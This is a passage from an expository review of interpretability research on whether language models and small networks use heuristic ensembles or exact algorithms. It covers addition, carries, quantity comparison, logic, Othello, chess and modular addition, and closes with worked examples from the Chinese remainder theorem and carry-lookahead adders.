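On the dial of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°, so the identity gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which is about −1, the cosine of 180°. The identity requires multiplication, whereas a neuron in GPT-J adds its inputs and applies a fixed curve to the total. Groups of neurons could approximate the products, but the researchers could not isolate that computation.

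This gap matters more than they acknowledge. They take the appearance of helix(a + b) at the equals sign as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm. But if a model represents every number as a helix, it may well represent the answer that way too, whatever method it used to add. They accept that the Clock may be one method among several, and they note that helix(a + b) has less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Llama is also the most accurate of the three, at 98%, compared with 81% for GPT-J and 77% for Pythia.

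### How far ahead a model looks for a carry

These findings all concern answers that fit in one token. Models that write one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2, must produce the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402 before the tens and units digits, even though the 4 depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead for carries. In 147 + 293, the tens give 4 + 9 = 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens give 4 + 5 = 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that ignores them can't reliably predict it.

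On sets of 100 sums, Mistral-7B and two versions of Gemma 2 did well when the tens column alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds. They did worse when the tens digits added up to 9, so that the carry depended on the units column. Llama 3, which writes three digits per token, had the same weakness on six-digit numbers when a carry came from two columns to the right of the token it was writing.

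The researchers also intervened on the neurons in Gemma 2 9B that respond to the tens. They ran the model on 347 + 231, which has no carry, and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on 347 + 482, which has one. Across 200 such pairs, the probability that the answer started with 5 fell by an average of 50 percentage points, and the probability that it started with 6 rose by 49. This is good evidence that information about the carry from the next column affects which digit the model writes.

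The evidence that models ignore everything further away is weaker. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-column method should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, as equally common. With random digits, ten of the hundred possible pairs add up to 9, and a method that guesses at random in those cases would be right 95% of the time. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8%, higher than either estimate.

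The results on their difficult sums support the same conclusion. Half of these sums need the carry (246 + 155) and half don't (256 + 142). A model with no information about the units digits would average 50% across the two halves, even if it favored one guess. Gemma 2 9B got 94% and 80% of the complete answers right on the two halves, and Mistral got 77% and 71%, so both models must be using some information about the units.

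### A carry with a decimal point

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that could explain this. They propose that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. For the carry into the hundreds, the quantity is

carry potential = (total of the tens column ÷ 10) + (total of the units column ÷ 100)

For 147 + 293, the tens digits contribute 1.3 and the units digits 0.10, for a total of 1.40. For 147 + 255, the total is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. Both round down to a carry of 1. But if the model's estimate is slightly noisy, 1.40 will still round down to 1, while 1.02 could easily fall below 1 and produce no carry. The units digits always affect the estimate, but with a tenth of the weight of the tens digits, so the model's answers would look much like those of a model that uses digits only one column ahead.

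Wen and colleagues tested the idea by giving Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The pattern fitted a noise level of about 0.05. With that much noise, the risk of a wrong carry would be about 34% for 147 + 255 and practically zero for 147 + 293. For 150 + 240, whose tens digits add up to 9 as they do in 147 + 255, the potential is 0.90 and the risk only 2%. Gemma and Mistral may have more or less noise than Qwen, but a risk that varies this way fits their scores better than a coin toss does.

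The researchers also trained classifiers to read the column total and the carry potential from the model's internal state. A digit computed from the two readings was right 87% of the time. Supplying the true column total raised this to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96%, so most of the errors come from the carry.

Their evidence that the model uses the continuous quantity is less convincing. They pushed the model's final state from the average for "column total 3, carry 1" toward the average for "column total 3, carry 2", and the answer changed from 4 to 5. But those averages also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so the push should change the answer whether or not the model represents a continuous carry. The researchers acknowledge they have not located the circuit that does the arithmetic.

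### One mechanism or several?

Many of these descriptions are compatible. The dial of 10 does the same job as Claude's last-digit path, and the dial of 100 and the plain number do the job of the rough-size path. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. Estimating the carry potential also amounts to estimating the size of the sum. For 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the carry potential is 1.02. Together they make 4.02, which is the answer, 402, measured in hundreds.

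The closest link between single neurons and an overall procedure comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a 12-month cycle. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition across all the tasks tested, and they form separate clusters, one for each period. A researcher who examined one of these neurons alone might label it a heuristic for remainders, but together the clusters look like parts of a single method.

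Some disagreements remain. Some of Claude's important features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't correspond to any wave. Zhou and colleagues found that attention heads do much of the remainder calculation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that feedforward blocks do most of the adding. The extra training that Zhou and colleagues gave their model might explain this difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

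The accounts also differ on how models combine two numbers into one sum, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. Claude's table-like features may perform this step. If a model stores separate facts about final digits, damaging the one for 6 and 9 should disrupt 36 + 59 but not 37 + 58. If it adds angles with one general operation, damaging that operation should disrupt both. Ameisen and colleagues' experiments on 36 + 59 don't include this comparison.

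It is also unclear whether models represent carries as separate steps. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan could read digit totals and carries from the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, before the answer was readable. That order resembles column addition, but a classifier can read information that the model never uses. Models' errors are also inconclusive. *AI-rithmetic*, a study of frontier models presented in 2026, traces most of their mistakes on long sums to misaligned digits or failed carries. A failed carry could come from a skipped step in column addition or from a noisy estimate that falls on the wrong side of a whole number.

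Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that it is a mistake to expect one mechanism behind each ability. In their view, groups of parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, produce a language model's outputs, and several different groups may each be enough for a task. That could be true of addition, but parallel parts can also belong to one method, as the four dials do. One test is whether the parts can replace one another. In Zhou and colleagues' model they can't, because accuracy fell to 6% without the slow waves and to 27% without the fast ones. Removing single rules from Llama3-8B, as Nikankin and colleagues did, caused much less harm. A model may therefore have many interchangeable rules for the last digit and many for the rough size, and still need both kinds to add.

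## Do models use heuristic ensembles in logic, comparison and board games?

Addition suits heuristics because a rule for the last digit and a rule for the rough size together leave only one answer. Other tasks may not divide into rules as easily. Researchers have also examined the internal workings of models that compare lengths, complete logical arguments and play board games, and found heuristics in some, ordered steps in others, and sometimes both in the same model.

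### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

One way to answer is to convert both lengths to meters and compare them, which shows that 110 cm, or 1.1 m, is shorter than 1.2 m. Another is to weigh two cues separately. The number 110 is much larger than 1.2, which suggests the first length is longer, but a meter is longer than a centimeter, which suggests the second is. Each cue is a heuristic because it ignores either the unit or the number.

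*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tests these accounts on seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. The researchers measure how close a comparison is by its margin. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, this is

margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The logarithms are base ten, and 0.01 and 1 are the lengths in meters of a centimeter and a meter. A negative margin means the second quantity is larger. Qwen3-4B-Base made almost no mistakes when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but it got only 75% to 79% right when they differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

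The researchers then tried to predict how strongly the model would prefer one answer to the other. The table shows how much of the variation in this preference each set of facts explained, for metric lengths:

| Facts used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Exact differences between the numerals and between the units | 71.2% | 6.3% |
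| Both quantities on one scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| The margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |

A model that used only the crude cues in the top row would answer "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m" the same way and get one wrong, because in both questions the first numeral is larger and the first unit is smaller. The tested model's errors did cluster where the two cues nearly cancel out. But the quantities are also almost equal there, and a model that converted units imprecisely would fail on them too, so the fit on close comparisons is better evidence that the model uses cues.

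The fit on all comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers assumed that the model's preference grows in proportion to the margin. When they allowed an S-shaped relationship instead, the margin alone gave the best overall fit, though it still fit close comparisons poorly. Some of the 76.3% may also come from pairs like 1.1 m and 1.2 m, where the units match and choosing the larger numeral is correct.

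The researchers also searched the model's internal state for one part that tracks the difference between the numerals and another that tracks the difference between the units, then replaced both with activity from other prompts. For example, if the numeral difference comes from "300 cm or 2 m" (2.18) and the unit difference comes from "5 mm or 7 cm" (−1), the total is 1.18, so the model should choose the first quantity. The model gave the expected answer 89.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% when the researchers instead replaced parts that track each quantity on a common scale. Chance was 50%.

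These interventions are good evidence that the model compares numerals and units partly separately, but not that it compares them crudely. The researchers calculated the expected answers by adding the two exact differences, and this sum, the margin, always gives the right answer. A model could therefore keep the two comparisons separate and still follow an exact algorithm. The researchers accept that exact and heuristic computation may coexist. When a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote out its reasoning, it often converted the units explicitly.

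### Logic with letters

Logic seems a harder case for heuristics, because an argument's validity depends on its form, not its subject. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) examines how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C. Some early attention heads raise B's score because B followed "All A are" the first time. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice, and one head then lowers B's score. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, where it gets the highest score.

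The model did as well as before when the researchers kept only the heads in this circuit, and worse when they removed those heads. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "Each A is B", so it doesn't depend on the content of the argument.

It is less clear that the circuit follows a rule of logic. Its central step amounts to "don't repeat the term that appears in both premises". The same step could complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, although that conclusion doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid arguments, in 15 forms. Accuracy ranged from 4% to 84% across the forms and was below 60% on every form containing "no" or "not". This looks more like a content-independent heuristic than a general method for syllogisms (two-premise arguments of this kind).

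*A Implies B* (2024) describes something closer to a step-by-step procedure. In one of its problems, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C. The model has to write a short proof, starting with the relevant fact, A. In Gemma 2 9B, one group of attention heads finds the rule that ends in C, and a second moves this information to the position where the answer will appear. A third looks up the facts about A and B, and a fourth selects A.

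To test this circuit of 13 heads, the researchers gave every other attention head its activity from a version of the problem where the question is about E and the proof starts with D. The model's preference for A over D was still 94% of its usual size. When they left any one of the four groups out of the circuit, the preference fell to 17% or reversed. So the groups can't replace one another, as many of the rules in arithmetic can.

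The feedforward blocks, which do most of the computation in arithmetic, mattered little here. This makes sense because the model has to find the right rule earlier in the text before it can tell which facts matter, and attention heads are the components that retrieve earlier text. A model can be accurate without separating these steps, though. The researchers also trained small three-layer models on this task alone, which mixed the steps together and were still almost always right. Gemma 2 9B got about 83% of the problems right.

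In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for stages in a wider range of problems. They tested four models on 11 rules of logic, with problems such as "A is true, B is false, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". Removing information about the facts did the most damage in the early layers, while removing information about the expression in brackets did the most in the middle layers, and about the question in the late layers. The order stayed the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text.

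Chen and colleagues limit this claim to problems that the models solve. They analyzed pairs of problems that differ in one fact, and only those pairs where the model got both right. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B got both right in 75% of pairs, but Mistral-7B did so in only 35%. Guessing would give 25%, so Mistral's sample probably includes many lucky guesses. The order of the stages also does not establish whether the middle layers apply one general rule for "or" or use separate heuristics for common combinations of facts.

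All findings of a single circuit warrant caution for another reason. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard search methods assume that one mechanism handles every example of a task. They return one circuit without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. If a model used one heuristic for half of the problems and another for the rest, such a search could merge them into what looks like a single procedure.

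### When the premises are false

Problems written with letters can't show whether a model's knowledge of the world interferes with its logic, so Kim and colleagues also tested problems written with words. For example, the model should complete "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are" with "blond", even though the second premise is false. Removing the circuit they had found with letters still made the model worse at these problems. Keeping only that circuit restored its performance when the premises were true, but not in cases like this one.

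Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the argument, for example by replacing pilots with something else, which shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". On average, this made no difference in arguments written with letters, but in arguments written with words it reduced the right answer's lead by 0.66 logits, though the effect varied widely between arguments. The researchers conclude that additional heads bring in knowledge about particular words and interfere with the circuit.

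Newer and larger models also confuse validity with the truth of the conclusion, much as people do. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested whether models could tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones. Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written steps, recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion. It recognized only 61% of valid arguments with false conclusions, such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 67.5% of those with true ones.

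Qwen2.5-32B was right in more than 60% of the cases where the believability of the conclusion conflicted with the logic of the argument. A model that relied only on believability would have got all of these cases wrong, so Qwen2.5-32B's answers also depend on the argument's form.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how the model confuses validity with truth. They compared its internal state when it called an argument valid with its state when it called one invalid, and did the same for statements it called true or false. The two differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the truth difference in certain late layers could change the model's verdict on validity, and adding the validity difference could change its verdict on truth. Some of this overlap might arise because "valid" and "true" are similar answers. But the researchers also reduced the bias by pushing the model's state away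 from its average for truth judgments and toward its average for validity judgments. The average gap in accuracy between arguments where belief helped and those where it hurt fell from 35 points to 7, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Knowledge doesn't always interfere with a stepwise method. Lindsey and colleagues traced a two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, that operates alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Both lead to the same answer.

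The California features that changed the answer to Sacramento came from a prompt about Oakland, so the step from a state to its capital doesn't depend on one city or one sentence. It seems to be specialized for states, though. When the researchers swapped in features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer.

These swaps show that the longer route can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributes in the ordinary case, when both favor Austin. A model might also rely more on shortcuts for famous pairs of places than for obscure ones.

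### Othello-GPT's board patterns

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Researchers trained it on lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello, such as "C3, C4, D5", to predict which moves are legal next. Its input never includes the board. In Othello, a player places a piece on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's pieces lies between it and another of the player's pieces. The pieces in between then change sides, so one move can change who owns many squares.

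Othello-GPT's top-ranked move is illegal about 0.01% of the time. Simple classifiers can identify the owner of each square from the model's internal state. If researchers alter this internal representation of the board, the model predicts moves that are legal on the altered board.

Researchers who examined the Othello model in 2024 concluded that it more likely uses a large collection of independent heuristics than follows the rules of the game. One heuristic is that if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is sometimes wrong, and the model then needs more layers to arrive at the right board. Across many positions, its estimate of who owns a square shifts back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if imperfect heuristics were correcting one another.

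The step from the board to legal moves also appears to use many small rules. In total, 1,036 patterns of pieces can make a move legal. The researchers looked for neurons that are active when, and only when, one of a small group of these patterns is on the board, and scored each neuron from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect detector. In three layers, the neurons that scored above 0.99 covered 75% of the patterns. With a cutoff of 0.9 and no limit on which neurons counted, coverage rose to 91%. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is a useful heuristic because corner squares can't be legal in the first few moves.

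But whether each of these neurons carries a rule by itself is less certain. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 made its move less likely by an average of only 1.5%. In the last layer, switching one off made the move 15% more likely, so those neurons suppress the moves whose patterns they detect. Redundancy could explain the small effects, as it does in arithmetic, or groups of neurons could carry the rules together, as Du and colleagues' results for addition suggest.

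The researchers also couldn't rule out that Othello-GPT has a compact algorithm in addition to its heuristics. The model can't replay the game one move at a time within a forward pass, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has eight layers. It therefore has to do much of the computation in parallel, but rules that run in parallel might still together form an algorithm.

### Looking ahead in chess

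Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move in one forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores about any square.

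The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chose the knight move based only on how the current position looks, there would be no special reason for h4 to affect its choice.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, then copied the network's activations for a single square from the changed position into its run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an effect on the correct first move equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination,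 had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Cutting this link had a much larger effect than cutting the head's 4,095 other links together. A simple classifier could predict the third move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. These results suggest that the network computes a later move and uses it to choose the current one.

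*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they deliberately chose puzzles that are hard to solve with heuristics.

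The network may look ahead successfully and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but chose a different one in its final output. It solved 23,601 puzzles by the same criteria. The failures also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. Most of the abandoned solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

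Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles that it had failed in this way. This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the figure probably overstates how often the network had found the solution and then discarded it. In a more general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive will help with some of them whether or not it has looked ahead.

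### Ensembles, procedures and mixtures

Othello-GPT is the clearest case of a heuristic ensemble outside arithmetic. Quantity comparison is probably another, though it has only two main cues, and the intervention results would also fit an exact method. The best example of a structured procedure is in Gemma 2, which finds a rule, looks up the facts and then decides, at least on short problems written with letters. GPT-2's circuit for syllogisms also has ordered steps, but they seem to carry out a heuristic.

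Models combine structured procedures with heuristics when they solve verbal syllogisms, name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and play chess. In the Dallas example, the shortcut and the two-step route support the same answer, so having both may make the model more reliable. In syllogisms, a belief about the world can override a sound method, and in chess, a bias toward safe moves can do the same. Finding a structured procedure inside a model is therefore not enough to predict its answer, because other components also affect the final scores.

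## Can many partial rules together make up an exact algorithm?

A set of partial rules can provably give the right answer for every input it is meant to handle, as adding two small numbers shows.

### How close an estimate has to be

A rough estimate and the correct last digit, the two cues that pick out 95 for 36 + 59, are enough to find any sum exactly if the estimate is off by at most 4. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so every wrong answer with that digit is at least 6 away from the estimate. The nearest number with the right last digit is therefore always the correct sum.

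One way to get an estimate this good is to round each number to the nearest multiple of 5, which changes it by at most 2, and then add. For 32 + 47, the estimate is 30 + 45 = 75. The answer must end in 9 because 2 + 7 = 9. The nearest number to 75 that ends in 9 is 79, which is the correct sum.

Rounding to the nearest ten isn't accurate enough, because it can change each number by as much as 5. For 34 + 54, it gives 30 + 50 = 80. The answer must end in 8, and the nearest such number to 80 is 78, but the right answer is 88. In general, an estimate off by 6 to 14 leads to an answer off by 10.

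Both versions combine the same last-digit rule with an estimate that is often wrong. The version that rounds to multiples of 5 is exact for every pair of whole numbers because its estimate can only be off by a limited amount. Examining the last-digit rule alone would not reveal this.

### Narrowing down 226 − 68

The rules below illustrate how a few cues like those in Llama3-8B could determine the answer to 226 − 68. They do not describe what the model does.

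| Rule added | Results that fit all the rules so far |
|---|---|
| From 150 to 180 | 31 numbers |
| Even | 16 numbers |
| Leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

If each rule gives a point to every number that fits it, 158 gets four points and every other number gets at most three.

Rules of this kind would work for almost every result in the range. Two numbers that leave the same remainders when divided by 2, 3 and 5 must differ by a multiple of 30. The only such pair in the range is 150 and 180, so the ensemble would tie between them on 218 − 68 = 150. Ending the range at 179 would fix this. Someone who tested the original rules on a few dozen subtractions could easily miss the flaw.

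### The Chinese remainder theorem

Remainders combine this well because of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if several whole numbers have product n and no two of them share a factor greater than 1, every number from 0 to n − 1 has its own combination of remainders when divided by them.

For 7 and 13, n is 91. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the rule for 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. They leave remainders of 3, 2, 1, 0, 6, 5 and 4 when divided by 7. Each remainder appears exactly once, so only 10 fits both rules.

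No two numbers from 0 to 90 leave the same remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If they did, their difference would be a multiple of both 7 and 13, and therefore of 91. But two different numbers in this range are always less than 91 apart.

The theorem also makes it possible to add in separate pieces. Modular addition is addition on a dial, where the count returns to 0 after the highest number. On a dial numbered 0 to 90, 60 + 41 gives 10, because 101 is 10 more than 91. When divided by 7, 60 and 41 leave remainders of 4 and 6, which add up to 10, and dividing that by 7 leaves 3. When divided by 13, they leave remainders of 8 and 2, which also add up to 10. The answer must therefore leave 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, and 10 is the only number on the dial that does both.

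Neither of these small sums uses the result of the other, and each leaves several candidates. Yet if each number gets a point for every sum it fits, the right answer gets the most points for all 8,281 pairs of numbers on the dial, so this ensemble of heuristics is also exact.

The choice of divisors matters. Remainders after division by 4 and 6 can't distinguish 0 from 12, even though 12 is less than 4 × 6, because 4 and 6 share a factor. In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to language models, the components with periods 2 and 5 add no information to a perfectly read component with period 10. They can only make the last digit easier to read reliably.

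### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks that learn modular addition are the best evidence that training can produce exact ensembles. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can check all of them and study every neuron.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that solved such sums by the Clock method of adding angles on a circle. It then scores every possible answer c to a + b:

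Clock score of c = cos(w × (a + b − c)), where w = 2πk ÷ 59

The frequency k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle before returning to 0. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all other numbers.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes another method. Adding angles requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. When the researchers fixed the attention so it couldn't respond to the input, networks learned to use the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead.

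An ordinary clock face shows why midpoints help. The numbers 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4 if we start again after 12, and so do 6 and 10. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, and these lines divide the clock face like slices of a pizza. The score is

Pizza score of c = |cos(w × (a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w × (a + b − c))

The new factor is the midpoint's distance from the center of the circle, which is 0 for opposite numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, as do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. On a dial of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are.

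A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another. The three main circles in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, such as 10 and 36, the distance factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

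When the researchers kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% with three circles (a footnote gives 99.7% for the three main ones) and 100% with six. They describe this as error correction "achieved via ensembling".

### Blurred remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder method.

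Suppose a neuron's activity rises and falls in 11 full waves around a dial of 66 numbers. Each wave covers exactly six numbers, so the neuron is equally active on 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, the numbers that leave no remainder when divided by 6. Mathematicians call a set of numbers with the same remainder a coset.

A dial of 67 numbers has no such sets, because 67 is prime. Eleven waves now cover slightly more than six numbers each. The neuron is most active on 0, nearly as active on 6 and 61, and a little less active on 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset:

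{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

Here c is the center, and d, which is 6 in this example, is the step that brings the wave almost back to the same height. The set extends k₁ steps in one direction and k₂ in the other. It is like a remainder class, except that its members are only similar for this neuron, not equivalent.

The proposed algorithm uses several frequencies. For each one, a group of neurons gives higher scores to the approximate cosets that contain the right answer. A single frequency leaves many plausible candidates, but adding the scores across the frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

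McCracken and colleagues tested this account by replacing the activity of individual neurons with simple waves. Across many training settings, the networks still got every sum right, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated combination of waves. On the dial of 66, networks also tended to learn the frequencies that produce exact cosets.

This is strong evidence that the neurons compute waves, but weaker evidence for one universal algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the definition can cover networks that combine their waves in quite different ways.

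*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, strengthens the case for a shared method. They compared hundreds of trained networks and found that supposed Clock networks also start with midpoints. They conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". If the same is true of language models, it could explain why Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the multiplication that the Clock method requires.

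### Why a few frequencies are enough

With perfect precision, a single clock would be enough on a dial of 59, because only the right answer gets the top score. But the closest wrong answer scores only 0.006 less, so a little noise could change the result. Adding the scores from clocks with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 raises the smallest gap to 1.06, because a wrong answer that comes close on one clock is far away on at least one other.

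The number of clocks needed grows very slowly with the size of the dial. Suppose a randomly chosen frequency places a given wrong answer too close to the right one a quarter of the time. With m independent frequencies, the chance that it is too close on all of them is (1/4)^m. A dial of n numbers has n − 1 wrong answers, so about n ÷ 4^m of them should be too close on every frequency. This falls below 1 when m is greater than the base-four logarithm of n, which is about three for 59 numbers and just over six for 4,999.

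McCracken and colleagues make this more precise with the condition

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] ÷ [ln(π/δ) − 1]

If the condition is met, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ × m with a probability of at least ρ. When ρ is one half and δ is about 0.156, the condition reduces to m > ln n. On a dial of n = 91 numbers, m = 5 frequencies therefore give at least an even chance that the right answer leads by more than 0.78.

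In networks trained on dials of up to 4,999 numbers, the count of learned frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. But the proof uses approximations and assumes random frequencies, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular network is exact.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds for every sum. The paper studies a network of 512 neurons that adds numbers modulo 23. Each neuron follows one frequency and has its own phase (the position where its wave begins). A single neuron contributes toward the right answer but also adds noise that depends on its phase. Most of this noise cancels out if the neurons cover every frequency equally, have equal strength and have evenly balanced phases.

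Apart from an overall scale, the remaining score is −1 for every number, plus 23/2 for a + b and 23/4 for each of 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5. The numbers 10 and 18 score 4.75 each, because they are 5 + 5 and 9 + 9, and every other number scores −1. The right answer scores higher than these false peaks on every sum, although no single neuron is reliable.

The proof assumes neurons that square their input, unlike the standard ones in the trained network. But when He and colleagues switched the trained network to squaring, it still got every sum right. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for standard neurons with random phases, the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the network gains neurons.

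### Adding without waiting for the carry

Modular addition on a single dial has no carries, so these networks don't show how parallel rules could replace steps that depend on one another, but electronic circuits do. In column addition, a carry from the units may have to pass through every other column. Charles Babbage designed a way to anticipate carries in the 1800s, and engineers later used the same idea in a circuit called a carry-lookahead adder, which works out carries in parallel.

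Consider 3 + 5 with three-digit binary numbers, whose places are worth 4, 2 and 1. In binary, 3 is 011 and 5 is 101. A carry moves from the fours into the eights if any of these checks succeeds:

| Check | Result for 3 + 5 |
|---|---|
| Both numbers have a 1 in the fours place | No |
| Both have a 1 in the twos place, and at least one has a 1 in the fours place | No |
| Both have a 1 in the units place, and at least one has a 1 in each of the twos and fours places | Yes |

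Write g for "both numbers have a 1 in this place" and p for "at least one does". The complete set of carries is then

carry into the twos = g₁

carry into the fours = g₂ or (p₂ and g₁)

carry into the eights = g₄ or (p₄ and g₂) or (p₄ and p₂ and g₁)

For 3 + 5, all three carries are 1. Each digit of the answer is 1 if its place has an odd number of 1s, counting the carry into it. The units, twos and fours places each have two 1s, so those digits are 0. The final carry puts a 1 in the eights place, which gives 1000, or 8.

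The six checks all use the original digits, so the circuit can do them at the same time. A researcher who recorded the parts one by one would find detectors for particular arrangements of digits, rather like the pattern neurons in Llama3-8B. Each detector is incomplete, because a carry can happen when it doesn't fire. Together with the final step, the detectors correctly add all 64 pairs of numbers from 0 to 7.

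Leaving out the longest check would make the circuit wrong on only four pairs: 1 + 7, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 and 7 + 1. It would output 0 for each of them and still be right 94% of the time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a set of rules is complete.

The adder also shows that an algorithm that must finish in few steps can consist of a collection of local checks. A transformer must finish in few steps too, so we should expect to find local checks in it whether or not it has learned an exact method.

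### One rule for every size

A circuit that adds three-digit numbers can't add four-digit numbers. A method for numbers of any length corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length, and nothing so far requires these circuits to have anything in common. Each could store the right answers for all inputs of its length. In theory, such a family could even decide which computer programs eventually stop, a problem that no single program can solve.

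Computer scientists exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that one finite program must be able to generate the circuit for every input size. Carry-lookahead adders meet this requirement. The circuit runs one check for each pair of a starting place and an end place, where the end place is either the same place or further left. It checks whether both numbers have a 1 at the starting place and whether, at every place after that through the end place, at least one number has a 1. This rule produces six checks for three-digit binary numbers and 5,050 for hundred-digit ones.

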